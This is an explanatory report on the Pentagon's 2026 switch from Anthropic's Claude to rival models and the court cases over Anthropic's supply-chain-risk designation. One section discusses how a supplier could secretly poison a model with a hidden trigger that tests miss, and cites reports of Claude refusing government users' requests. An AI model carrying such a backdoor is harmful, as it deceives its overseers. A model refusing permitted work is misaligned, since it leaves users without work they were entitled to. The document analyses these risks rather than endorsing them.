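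Michael sounded more relaxed than Stanley on the day Stanley's estimate was published. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO ‘pretty confident’ about life after Anthropic* (2026), he said the Pentagon had deployed OpenAI's models "in the last few weeks" and would deploy Gemini next. He expected minimal disruption because "the workflows are very similar". The two officials were probably talking about different systems. Michael also described the models moving up to other classification levels, which suggests that OpenAI's had not yet reached all the networks where Claude was in use.

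Michael himself said, in remarks quoted by CSIS, that the Pentagon could not simply turn on a few other models when the dispute began because its classified systems "take a lot of work to integrate on". Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who is now a researcher at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that software changes inside the Pentagon can be "excruciating" and that even installing Microsoft Office takes many months.

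The work on Maven seems to have taken between three and five months. Bloomberg reported around 21 May that the military still relied heavily on Claude in Maven, and on 10 September Michael said that the move had finished "months ago". If both are right, Palantir completed the change between late May and about July. That is slower than "simple" implies, but well within the six months. Some of the time may have gone to security approval rather than rewriting software.

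The cost of the change and who paid for it are not public. Jeans and Stone put the potential value of Palantir's Maven-related contracts at more than $1 billion, but that covers the whole system over several years. The Pentagon's budget request for the 2027 fiscal year includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle management platform together, and CSIS mentions no separate amount for replacing Claude.

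Palantir's later account implies that the work did not end with the new models. Shyam Sankar, its chief technology officer, said in an October interview that the company had put a lot of work since the dispute into letting customers swap models safely (Constantin, 2026, *Palantir CTO says he doesn’t regret working with Anthropic*). This suggests that changing models had not been simple in every sense. Probably the source who called it simple meant installation, while Sankar meant everything needed to trust the result.

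Sankar also said that month that people who build AI applications for the Pentagon choose which models they use (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). This gives users more freedom, but it also spreads the testing among many people, some of whom will be better at it than others.

### The comparison with 25 users

The Pentagon ran its own comparison of models while Palantir worked on Maven. Most of what is known about it comes from one senior official, who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg in May. The tests began in early March and involved 25 "power users", people who already used the department's AI tools heavily. They came from five of the military's theater commands, which run operations in different parts of the world. The models tested included OpenAI's and Google's. Bloomberg does not mention whether Claude was included as a baseline.

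The users worked on a digital platform separate from Maven, so they could try unproven models without disturbing operations against Iran. A neutral platform is also fairer than one that developers had adjusted to Claude. But the tests could not show how a model would behave with Maven's own prompts, documents and tools. A model that did best on the separate platform could still fail in a Maven workflow, so Palantir would have needed other tests.

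According to the official, the models responded differently when users gave them identical prompts, and tailoring the prompts to each model helped users get better results. This agrees with the research on prompts and shows why a fair comparison is hard to design. Identical prompts favor whichever model happens to suit the wording, while results from tailored prompts depend partly on the effort and skill that went into writing them. It was sensible of the Pentagon to run both kinds of test, because the gap between the results gives some idea of how much work a model would need.

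The official said that some users had expected to prefer Anthropic's model, but that the Pentagon met less resistance to trying the others than it had feared. The Pentagon might decide that different models suit different situations. The official would not share measurements or interim rankings, but said the Pentagon might publish the final evaluation.

Suppose 15 of the 25 users, or 60%, preferred one model to another. The 95% interval, the range of true shares reasonably consistent with that result, would run from about 41% to 77%, so the model could be the favorite of three quarters of all such users or of a minority. If all 25 had chosen by tossing a coin, at least 15 would still have picked that model about 21% of the time. By the usual standard, at least 18 of the 25 would have to prefer the same model before chance became an unlikely explanation.

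Breaking the results down by command increases the uncertainty. With five users in each command, three out of five is also 60%, but the interval runs from about 23% to 88%. Samples this small would provide very little support for a claim that one command's users preferred Gemini and another's preferred GPT.

The interval also assumes that the Pentagon picked the 25 users at random, which it did not. Power users know more than most people about getting good results from a model, and those within one command probably share tasks and habits. If each user judged 40 pairs of answers, the Pentagon would have 1,000 judgments and a good idea of what these 25 people liked, but it would still know little about what everyone else liked.

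Users' preferences also don't show which model is more accurate. In the motor pool example, users might well have preferred the new model because it left fewer blanks and gave them less to check. Bloomberg describes the tests as finding out both which models users favored and which were most effective at supporting operations. Measuring effectiveness requires tasks with known correct answers. Stocktwits' *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic’s Mythos A ‘National Security Moment’* reports that Michael said around the time of the May agreements that the department was benchmarking OpenAI's and xAI's models against what it had used before, so the department may have run tests of this kind as well.

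The comparison is still useful for ruling out bad candidates, though a test this size is poor for ranking two good ones. Twenty-five experienced people can quickly tell if a model refuses reasonable requests, handles long documents badly or is too slow to use. They can also find out which prompts need rewriting, and they seem to have done so.

### Retraining and automation bias

Users also adapt to a model, learning over months which prompts work badly and which answers need checking. A new model makes some of that knowledge out of date. Kahn, who studies automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too readily), told Scientific American that she worried about "a slightly heightened risk" of it early in the change. People may keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones. The risk would be greatest for users who had built the most customized workflows around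 Claude's strengths and weaknesses.

Reasonable indirect evidence suggests that experience with an old model can mislead people using its replacement. Xu and Wu's results show that a model can get better on average and still fail on questions its predecessor answered reliably. Models also differ in how often they reply that they don't know. On Verint's test questions, Claude 3 Haiku did so in 11.7% of cases and Qwen3-32B, the company's main replacement for it, in 3.2%. Qwen3-32B also gave more correct answers, so Verint's customers gained from the change, but users who had come to rely on "don't know" replies as a warning would see fewer of them. Automation bias is well established in other fields, such as aviation, where pilots have missed problems that an automatic system failed to flag.

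The risk may be modest. Psychologists have documented the opposite reaction, called algorithm aversion, in which people stop trusting a program after they see it make a mistake. Users who liked Claude might examine its replacement more critically, at least at first. Kahn's wording was cautious, and she was talking only about the early stages. The comparison also gave at least 25 experienced users some practice with the new models before Maven's change was complete.

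Michael's point that the workflows are very similar could support either view. People have less to relearn, but if Maven's screens look the same after the change, little would remind users that a different model is producing the answers. The power users' willingness to try other models could likewise reflect open-mindedness or a readiness to trust whatever the system provides.

No public evidence settles the question for Maven. Settling it would take a direct test, in which instructors put known errors into exercise material and count how many of them users catch with each model. A long delay would make the test less useful, because Kahn's concern is mainly about the first weeks.

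Retraining is a large task because so many people use Maven. CSIS estimates that it has roughly 80,000 users, based on 20,000 in May 2025 and Palantir's own claim that the total doubles every six months. Although this calculation is rough, the 25 power users would be a tiny fraction of the total.

Most of the training that officials have described publicly is on the unclassified side. In July, members of the GenAI.mil task force taught sailors of the Pacific Fleet to build AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision. One official told Vincent in September that subordinates must run each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in, partly "to force that learning, because it's a different skill." People probably learn faster this way, but requiring them to use AI without also requiring them to check its answers could encourage the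 habit that worries Kahn.

Skill with a model is only part of what users lose or gain in a switch. Another official complained that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with Claude. The official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, which did not let users build agents, connect their own programs to the models or use the models inside their email. Training cannot make up for missing connections like these. Maven's users, on the classified side, already had many of these connections. The most useful lesson for them would be a list of the kinds of mistake that parallel running had found in the new model, with real examples from their own work.

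## How was work kept running during the switch?

While the Pentagon tested replacements, it kept its classified work running mainly by leaving Claude in place. Many civilian agencies cut Claude off within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it immediately. The health department announced that it would disable its version, and on 2 March told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", according to records that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reviewed. An office can usually recover if it decides to switch off a tool before checking what depends on it, but doing so would have been dangerous for a military that was using the model to plan airstrikes.

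Hegseth's order gave the Pentagon more time, but two parts of it conflicted. The Pentagon got Claude through contractors such as Palantir. Read literally, the order required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months but barred those contractors from dealing with Anthropic. Narrowing the ban to defense contracts did not resolve the conflict, because Maven is a defense contract. The March removal memorandum resolved it by giving contractors the same 180 days as the Pentagon's own organizations.

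### Exemptions from the removal order

Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, told commanders and agency heads in that memorandum to start with the systems that support critical missions. CBS News lists nuclear weapons, ballistic missile defense and cyber warfare among them. She allowed exemptions only "in rare and extraordinary circumstances", as Alper reported, and on these conditions:

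- The work had to be critical to a mission and directly support national security operations.
- There had to be no viable alternative to Anthropic's product.
- The organization had to submit a comprehensive plan for reducing the risk.
- Davies herself had to approve the request, since nobody else could.

Any exemption would also be temporary, according to TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), a court brief from four technology trade associations.

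The systems that had to stop using Claude first were also the most likely to qualify for an exemption to keep it, because a fault in a missile defense system and the sudden loss of a tool it depends on are both serious. Timing was a bigger limitation on exemptions. When there were few alternatives, nobody needed an exemption because the 180-day period had not ended. By the time an organization needed one, rival models were arriving on the classified networks, and it was harder to argue that no alternative existed.

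Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told Alper that he expected "a flurry of waiver requests". The Pentagon does not seem to have published how many it received or granted. The best-known exception is at the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon. In June Trump ordered agencies to end contracts with any company that tries to restrict how the government uses its AI, with strictly limited waivers for pressing needs. The NSA reportedly had such a waiver (Breaking Defense, 2026). News reports in April had said the agency was deploying Mythos, a new Anthropic model offered for defensive cybersecurity. That was a new use of an Anthropic product, so the exception is little evidence that ordinary Claude users got extra time.

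### The war with Iran

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Trump announced the phase-out around the time he approved the strikes on Iran. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News in March that the military was processing about 1,000 potential targets a day and striking most of them.

A rough calculation shows why a sudden cut-off would have been a problem. If Claude's summaries saved ten minutes of reading per target (an invented figure), losing them at 1,000 targets a day would add about 167 hours of reading a day, or 21 eight-hour shifts. The military could not quickly have found that many extra analysts with the right clearances and training, so it would have had to strike fewer targets or let people read less about each one. The Minab school strike shows how dangerous reading less can be.

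Bloomberg Government reported on 17 March that Stanley estimated the change could not begin before mid-April, about seven weeks into the six months. Until then, work could continue only with Claude or without a comparable model.

Other estimates were longer. In late February, people familiar with the dispute said that getting an equally powerful tool onto the classified networks could take three months, or even twelve or more, according to Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026). The military would have to test a new model and rework the data fed to it. It would also have to re-examine how it shared data in real time with the intelligence agencies, which also used Claude widely, and a command could not settle that by itself.

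Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, gave a still longer estimate, telling reporters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months, according to Air Force Times (2026). That was too pessimistic for Maven. By May, newer suppliers were saying that the military had cut the time to bring them onto secret and top secret systems from 18 months or longer to less than three months, according to ARY News' *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic*. The faster process may have kept the switch on schedule, but it could be harmful if the military saved the time by reducing testing rather than shortening queues.

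### The steps of a changeover

An organization that cannot afford an interruption usually replaces a system in five steps. The public evidence for them is uneven.

| Step | Purpose | What is known about the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Find everything that uses the old model | Officials asked commands, and later contractors, to report their use |
| Parallel running | Give both models the same work and compare the results | 25 users tested candidates on a separate platform, but there is no public account of two models sharing live work |
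| Cut-over | Make the new model the one people rely on | Maven's was complete by September, with no exact date |
| Fallback | Keep the old model ready in case the new one fails | No published plan, though some staff and contractors prepared a way back |
| Removal | Delete the old model and end access to it | Two memoranda set deadlines, the later one 29 September |

The inventory started with little information about usage. In February, Defense One wrote that the Pentagon did not really know how much its people used the new AI tools and was reportedly asking commands about their use of Anthropic's. Michael's description of US Indo-Pacific Command as "probably one of the premier users" was an impression rather than a count. Asking users could also miss some uses, because someone who clicks a "summarize" button in Maven may not know which model is behind it.

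Testing of the replacements was still going on in June, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

Fallback arrangements are the least documented part of the switch, although a military at war needs them most. In February, Defense One counted two large generative models on the classified networks, but only Claude was among the most advanced, so the immediate alternatives were a weaker model or manual work. Some offices had chosen manual work by 19 March, when Air Force Times published an official's account of staff searching large datasets with tools such as Microsoft Excel. The official thought the change was wasteful but said people were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". More than five months of the phase-out remained, so these offices seem to have given up Claude well before they had to.

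Other people delayed the switch. A Pentagon technologist said some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, hoping that Anthropic and the government would settle. Delaying was risky because, without a settlement, any workflow built on Claude in March would have to be rebuilt by September. But it kept a tested tool available while the alternatives were new. One contractor complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

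Contractors could also either move quickly to OpenAI, Google or xAI, or withdraw Claude in a way that would let them restore it if the Pentagon reversed its decision. The second option need not have cost much, because a company could save its old prompts, settings and test results and cut off only its access to the model. Those records would also help it judge a replacement, so they were worth keeping even if it never restored Claude.

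### What Anthropic offered

During the contract talks, Amodei repeatedly offered to help remove Claude if the Pentagon preferred another supplier. On 26 February, Anthropic added that its models would stay available on the terms it had proposed "for as long as required". In an interview the next day, after Trump's order, Amodei said the company would supply its technology for as long as it took to remove Claude and bring in a competitor, according to a transcript from The Singju Post.

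Amodei (2026) made the most specific offer on 5 March, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*. Anthropic would provide its models "at nominal cost", with continuing support from its engineers, for as long as the transition needed and the government allowed. This went further than Hegseth's order, which set a six-month maximum. The low price was also useful because an organization that runs two models in parallel normally pays for both.

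The model needed little from Anthropic to keep working, because a model does not change once deployed. If all of Anthropic's engineers had stopped work on 28 February, the copies on classified networks would probably have kept answering as before, as long as others maintained the servers and software around them.

Michael worried in February that during a mission "the model itself learns what you're trying to do" and stops working. A static model does not learn from its users in this way. It may still refuse a request, but testers can check for refusals before a mission by giving it similar requests.

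Anthropic's engineers could still help explain strange answers or fix problems users reported. They could also supply newer versions of Claude, although the Pentagon had little reason to test and approve a version it was about to remove. Before each new Claude model entered operational use, the Pentagon and cloud companies tested it with prompts that resembled real work and compared its answers with baselines and with people's responses. Anthropic did not run or supervise these tests. So the Pentagon probably already had some of the most useful material for the switch, because it could give the same prompts to GPT or Gemini.

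### What contractors had to do

The removal memorandum gave contracting officers 30 days to notify contractors, who then had to confirm in writing by the 180-day deadline that they had complied. A standard clause in most federal contracts also required contractors to make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether they used a banned supplier's products to perform the contract, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. They had three business days to report any use they found and ten to submit a plan for dealing with it.

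In March another law firm, Mayer Brown (2026), told clients they could request waivers for individual programs. But TechNet noted that Davies's memorandum prohibited waivers and allowed only exemptions that she granted herself. A contractor could still request a waiver, but its contracting officer had almost no authority to grant one.

The instructions took a long time to reach some companies. The Air Force issued its own order, less than a page long, on 21 May, Breaking Defense reported. Its research laboratory sent contractors a notice on 9 July that gave the 1 September deadline and asked them to report all use of Anthropic's products by 1 August. When the notice went out, 98 of the 180 days in the second memorandum had passed. A company that first heard of the deadline in that notice had 54 days to finish, though some companies had received earlier notices.

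Large contractors also had to pass the instructions to their own suppliers. General Atomics, which makes military drones, did so in April with its *GA Supplier Notification Regarding Anthropic* (2026). The notice asked suppliers to review the memorandum and take "appropriate measures, as needed", and warned that the company might ask them to confirm compliance. It did not tell them how to find Claude in their products.

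This can be difficult. Suppose a company sells the Army software for managing spare parts. One feature uses Claude to summarize mechanics' notes. Another, a subcontractor's search tool, may also use Claude. The company's programmers wrote some of the software with Claude Code, and its sales staff use Claude to draft letters to civilian customers.

The company has to replace the model behind the summaries and ask the subcontractor about the search tool. Its programmers need a different assistant for work on the Army contract. The ban, as officials later interpreted it, doesn't cover the letters to civilian customers. The existing code is harder to deal with, because once Claude's code is part of a larger program, it "cannot be cleanly extracted", according to TechNet, and often nobody can tell which lines Claude wrote. Turner raised a related problem with Alper, that a company may not know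 whether its software contains open-source code from Anthropic.

Removing old code would probably do little for security. Code that Claude wrote does not contact Anthropic unless someone programmed it to, and people can read and test it. But the standard clause covers anything a contractor uses to perform the contract, not just what it delivers. TechNet said its members were asking whether the broader ban in Hegseth's post covered code Claude wrote in products for commercial customers, and whether a cloud company with military contracts could still host Claude for civilians. They had no authoritative answers in April.

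The certification forms added to the confusion because different offices of the same agency sent different forms with different deadlines, according to Mayer Brown's *DoW's Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026). In July the firm had seen one so badly worded that a contractor could arguably tick either box. Some large contractors wrote their own versions, which asked suppliers either to certify after a full audit that they used no Anthropic products, or to admit using them and commit to removing them by a fixed date. Many questionnaires cited the law against false statements to the government, so a careless answer could have legal consequences. Mayer Brown advised companies to state exactly which contracts and systems they had checked.

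### Costs

No public source gives a total cost for contractors. TechNet said that some companies would need at least six months of development and model training to replace Claude at the same level of security, and that many had found no viable substitute for some of their Claude workflows. These claims call for some caution because TechNet made them in a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit, represented companies that wanted less compliance work, and gave no figures for individual members. But six months is believable for a product that uses Claude in many places, and the work would take up the entire phase-out even if it began on the first day.

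The Pentagon may end up paying part of its contractors' switching costs. Mayer Brown advised contractors to record the extra labor and delays, since these could justify a higher price or other relief under their contracts. Saunders expected the Pentagon's own staff to lose productivity, on top of the cost of new models. Developers lost Claude Code, which had been widely used, and faced losing the agents they had built to search large amounts of data. One senior official sympathized but said they should not have relied on a single tool.

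The exclusion from military contracts remained in force after the appeals court's decision on 25 September (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Lawyers at Blank Rome then advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The ban did not require this, but dropping the products may cost a company with many military contracts less than proving for each contract that its civilian use of Claude stays separate.

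## How did the court cases affect the switch?

Neither of Anthropic's two lawsuits stopped the Pentagon from replacing Claude. Anthropic did not dispute that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, and no judge ordered the military to keep using Claude. The rulings mattered more to contractors and civilian agencies, which needed to know whether they could still buy it.

Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March 2026. It needed two because Hegseth had designated the company a supply chain risk under two federal laws, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713. A company has 60 days to challenge an exclusion under § 4713 by petitioning the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, as Hickey (2026) explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*. No other court may review the exclusion. Anthropic took everything else, including the § 3252 designation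 and the February posts by Trump and Hegseth, to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, where Judge Rita Lin heard the case but could not rule on the § 4713 designation.

### What each law allows

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defense law that Congress passed in 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can use it | The secretary of defense | The head of a federal agency |
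| What it permits | Excluding a supplier from national security systems and from certain equipment bought for them | Barring contracts with a supplier, and subcontracts that use the supplier for the agency's work |
| Whose actions create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
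| Required finding | Exclusion is necessary, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Other safeguards | A risk assessment from the Pentagon's intelligence under secretary, and an explanation to Congress | Notice to the supplier and a chance to respond, which the agency may delay if the need is urgent |

Congress wrote § 3252 because it worried that a globalized technology industry left the military open to attack through its suppliers. A Pentagon instruction from 2012 described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Lin wrote in her March ruling, reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, that the government had never before applied this label to an American company.

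The 2018 law is broader in that the person who creates the risk need not be an adversary. But neither law allows the Pentagon to ban its contractors from all dealings with a supplier, as Hegseth's post had done. The government conceded in California that no statute authorized this part of his order.

### Opposite rulings in March and April

On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction blocking Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the § 3252 designation while the case continued. She wrote that Trump's order was broad enough to stop the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design a website, and that under Hegseth's order a company would have lost its defense work for using Claude in a customer service chatbot.

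The injunction let civilian agencies use Claude again, and contractors no longer had to fear losing military business over unrelated dealings with Anthropic. It did not help contractors that wanted to use Claude on defense contracts, because the § 4713 designation still stood. It also left the Pentagon free to move to other AI providers by lawful means. A week later the Pentagon issued its second removal memorandum and continued the switch.

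The government appealed on 2 April to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, but did not ask for an emergency order suspending the injunction. Both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

In Washington, Anthropic had asked for a stay, an order suspending the § 4713 designation until the court decided the case. It estimated that canceled contracts could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused the stay but agreed to hear the case quickly. The court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtained vital AI technology during a war.

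The court's order decided only who should bear the risk while the case went on. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called it "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The order was four pages long, and Lin's March ruling was 43, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

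The refusal left the Pentagon's label in force, while Lin's injunction still blocked the wider ban, Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. MeriTalk noted that contractors still could not use Anthropic's models on defense contracts.

### The final rulings

Three D.C. Circuit judges heard arguments on 19 May. Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, doubted that a court could second-guess Hegseth on this kind of risk. "This is a fundamental black box," Rao said of Claude. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" and saw no evidence of malice by Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

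Lin gave her final judgment first, ruling on 27 August that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair hearing and misused § 3252. Anthropic lost only some claims against agencies that had done little or nothing, and a claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin decided to cancel the § 3252 designation and Hegseth's order, and to permanently bar the agencies from carrying out the measures she had found unlawful.

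The judgment came on the last day of the original six months, after Maven had stopped using Claude, and the Pentagon did not have to reverse anything. The protection contractors had had since March became permanent unless a higher court overturned it, but they still could not use Claude on defense contracts. The government had not shown that the injunction harmed national security during its five months in force, which is modest evidence that the Pentagon did not need the wider ban to change suppliers safely.

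On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the § 4713 designation by two votes to one. Katsas wrote the opinion, Rao joined it and Henderson dissented. The ruling came four days before the Pentagon's final removal deadline, so contractors hoping for a reprieve did not get one. The Pentagon now had a full decision in its favor, where before it had only the refusal of a stay. The ruling did not affect Lin's judgment on the other designation and the wider bans.

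### Could Anthropic interfere with Claude?

The government changed its account of the danger as the cases went on. Michael warned in a memorandum of 2 March that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". In a court declaration on 17 March, he said the company's leaders were reasonably likely to alter the model or shut it off before or during an operation.

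Anthropic answered that it could not see, alter or shut down a model once the military had deployed it. In his next declaration, a week later, Michael dropped the claim about shutting Claude off and discussed only the risk in new versions. By the summer the government was telling Lin that real-time access was not its "true concern". It now feared that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future model by training it to behave in harmful ways the Pentagon would not notice.

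Poisoning is technically possible. Suppose a supplier trained a model to give bad advice only when a request mentioned a particular country and a particular weapon. The Pentagon might run thousands of tests without using that combination. Lin replied that nobody had shown the Pentagon's own tests of each new Claude model to be inadequate. She also noted that the Pentagon decides when to install a new version. If it distrusted the next Claude, it could keep the current one until it had a replacement. The Pentagon had begun auditing the Claude models it already had for malicious changes, and the government did not claim that the audit had found any.

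I think Lin was too confident about testing, since tests cannot rule out a hidden trigger that nobody thought to try. But they cannot rule one out in GPT, Gemini or Grok either. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so it had to argue that Anthropic itself was less trustworthy than its rivals.

Katsas concluded that, even without secret sabotage, the Pentagon could reasonably doubt whether Claude would perform "as needed and intended". Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, such as making biological or nuclear weapons, and to follow a "constitution", a set of written principles about how it should behave. According to the D.C. Circuit, such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing something a government user asked for. There had also been a dispute about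 whether Anthropic's contractual limits ruled out the use of Claude in an overseas operation.

This is a better argument than Michael's original one. A model can refuse a request because of its training without any connection to Anthropic, so the argument holds even though the company can't reach a deployed model. A commander whose model refuses a request has the same problem whether the supplier acted secretly or announced its principles in advance.

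The evidence for it is weaker than its logic, at least on Lin's reading of the facts. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention involved the commercial version of Claude, the two disputed limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had told the Pentagon that it did not object to Claude's use in the operation. The Pentagon could also test for refusals, which are much easier to find than hidden triggers.

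The replacements don't avoid the problem either, since OpenAI kept control of its own filters. The government could reply that OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" and had not questioned an operation, but that is again an argument about trust.

### Is an openly stated limit a "supply chain risk"?

Lin thought § 3252 plainly deals with covert acts or hacks, not with a supplier that openly, even stubbornly, insists on a contract term. She found no reason to think that a company that had stated its limits for two years and offered to help remove its product would turn to sabotage. She reasoned that the definition would no longer limit anything if a secretary could apply the label to any supplier that seemed too arrogant to trust.

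The D.C. Circuit had a broader definition to apply. Section 4713 requires only that "any person" may "otherwise manipulate" a product's design so as to deny or disrupt its use. Read literally, this could cover a company that trains a model to refuse. But it could also cover many other things, such as a drone maker programming its aircraft to stay away from airports, since that also denies the user a function. Lawyers usually read a catch-all phrase like this in light of the specific words before it, which here are about sabotage, malicious functions and extracting data.

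Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words point to different threats. Frazier accepts that legislative history does not settle what a law means. That history is still relevant here because the dispute is about how broadly a general phrase should apply.

Henderson's dissent also seems to have depended on the definition. According to a summary published with the D.C. Circuit docket, she argued that Anthropic "did fall" within it. This is probably an error for "did not", since "did fall" would mean she agreed with the majority on the main statutory question. It would also contradict her remark at the argument in May that she could see no malice in Anthropic's conduct.

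The two courts could both be right about the definitions, because the laws use different words. A domestic company with a usage policy fits awkwardly under "adversary" but less awkwardly under "any person". The majority's reading of § 4713 still seems too broad to me, because it gives the specific words very little effect.

### Was Anthropic punished for its speech?

The First Amendment bars the government from retaliating against a company for criticizing it, but the government may refuse to buy a product whose terms it dislikes. Anthropic had criticized the Pentagon and refused its terms within the same few weeks, so each court had to decide which had led to the designation.

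The Northern District of California had a good deal of evidence that Anthropic's speech influenced the government's actions. In his post, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". In his memorandum, Michael attributed the growing risk partly to its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government first raised the idea of a designation after newspapers had reported the dispute, and it acted one day after Amodei's public refusal.

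Lin also thought the stated fear of sabotage was not sincere. Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude, Michael had kept negotiating after the designation, and the government later discussed using a newer Anthropic model. All the documents supporting the designation date from after Hegseth announced it, except for one vendor's report, which identified no such risk.

The government argued that it would have made the same decision if Anthropic had refused the contract term in silence. Hegseth's ultimatum supports this argument because it tied the designation to the contract term. Lin answered that the government also claimed to fear secret changes to the model "regardless of" its contractual rights, so signing would not have prevented the designation. I find this the least convincing part of her reasoning, because a government lawyer's later description of the risk is weak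 evidence of what Hegseth would have done in February if Amodei had signed.

Katsas accepted the government's explanation that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because the company refused a term the Pentagon considered essential, not because it supported more regulation of AI. This explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but it is a much weaker explanation for why the arts endowment had to stop, or why a defense contractor could not use Claude to answer its civilian customers' questions.

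Lin's case included those wider measures and Katsas's did not, so some of the disagreement comes from the different scope of the two cases. The rest is a real disagreement, because both designations rested largely on Michael's memorandum, yet one court found retaliation in the § 3252 designation and the other found none in its counterpart.

Lin was also troubled by how far the government's position might go. At a hearing, she asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the lawyer would not give a yes or no answer.

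### Notice and urgency

Anthropic learned of the ban from social media and could respond only afterwards. Lin ruled that the Constitution required advance notice because the government had shown no emergency. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision of 18 August about Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. That court had held that the government must normally disclose its unclassified evidence and let a company reply before labeling it a security risk.

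Lin found other shortcuts under § 3252. The Pentagon's regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Hegseth stated that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing showed that anyone had considered one, such as the obvious option of ending the contracts in the ordinary way.

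The 2018 law lets an agency act first and give notice later if national security urgently requires it. Katsas found that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and then given it a fair chance to contest the decision. Anthropic had objected that the Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for up to six months. If Claude was safe enough to help plan a war until August, it is hard to see why the Pentagon could not wait a week or two for Anthropic's reply. The government could best answer that removing a tool takes time even when the danger is urgent. That justifies the long phase-out, but I don't think it justifies skipping advance notice.

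### Who supported each side

Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, and one supported the government. Anthropic's supporters included former service secretaries and retired senior officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. Two civil liberties groups, the ACLU and CDT (2026), filed another brief. The former military leaders' support is the most striking because the government's case rested on military need. But the number of briefs does not determine what a statute means, and companies that sell to the government have an interest in limiting its power to exclude them.

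The government's one brief came from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) agreed with Lin that the words "national security" must not end judicial review, and that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. He objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when an essential AI supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. In *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, Eastman (2026) welcomed the September ruling for a similar reason, arguing that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

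That is true, but Lin had already accepted that the Pentagon could drop Anthropic. She rejected the claim that it needed this particular label to do so. The government gave one practical reason for the label, that ordinary purchasing powers might not keep Claude out of subcontractors' products. This is a fair point because so much of the Pentagon's software comes through other companies. Lin replied that Michael's memorandum had not mentioned this concern and that existing rules already deal with subcontractors.

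The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had backed Anthropic, argued in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the range of conduct that can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain where they stand. Any company that sells software with a usage policy now has some reason to ask whether a dispute over that policy could lead to its exclusion.

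### The rehearing petition and what it could change

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also said that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicted with Lin's. The petition did not suspend the designation.

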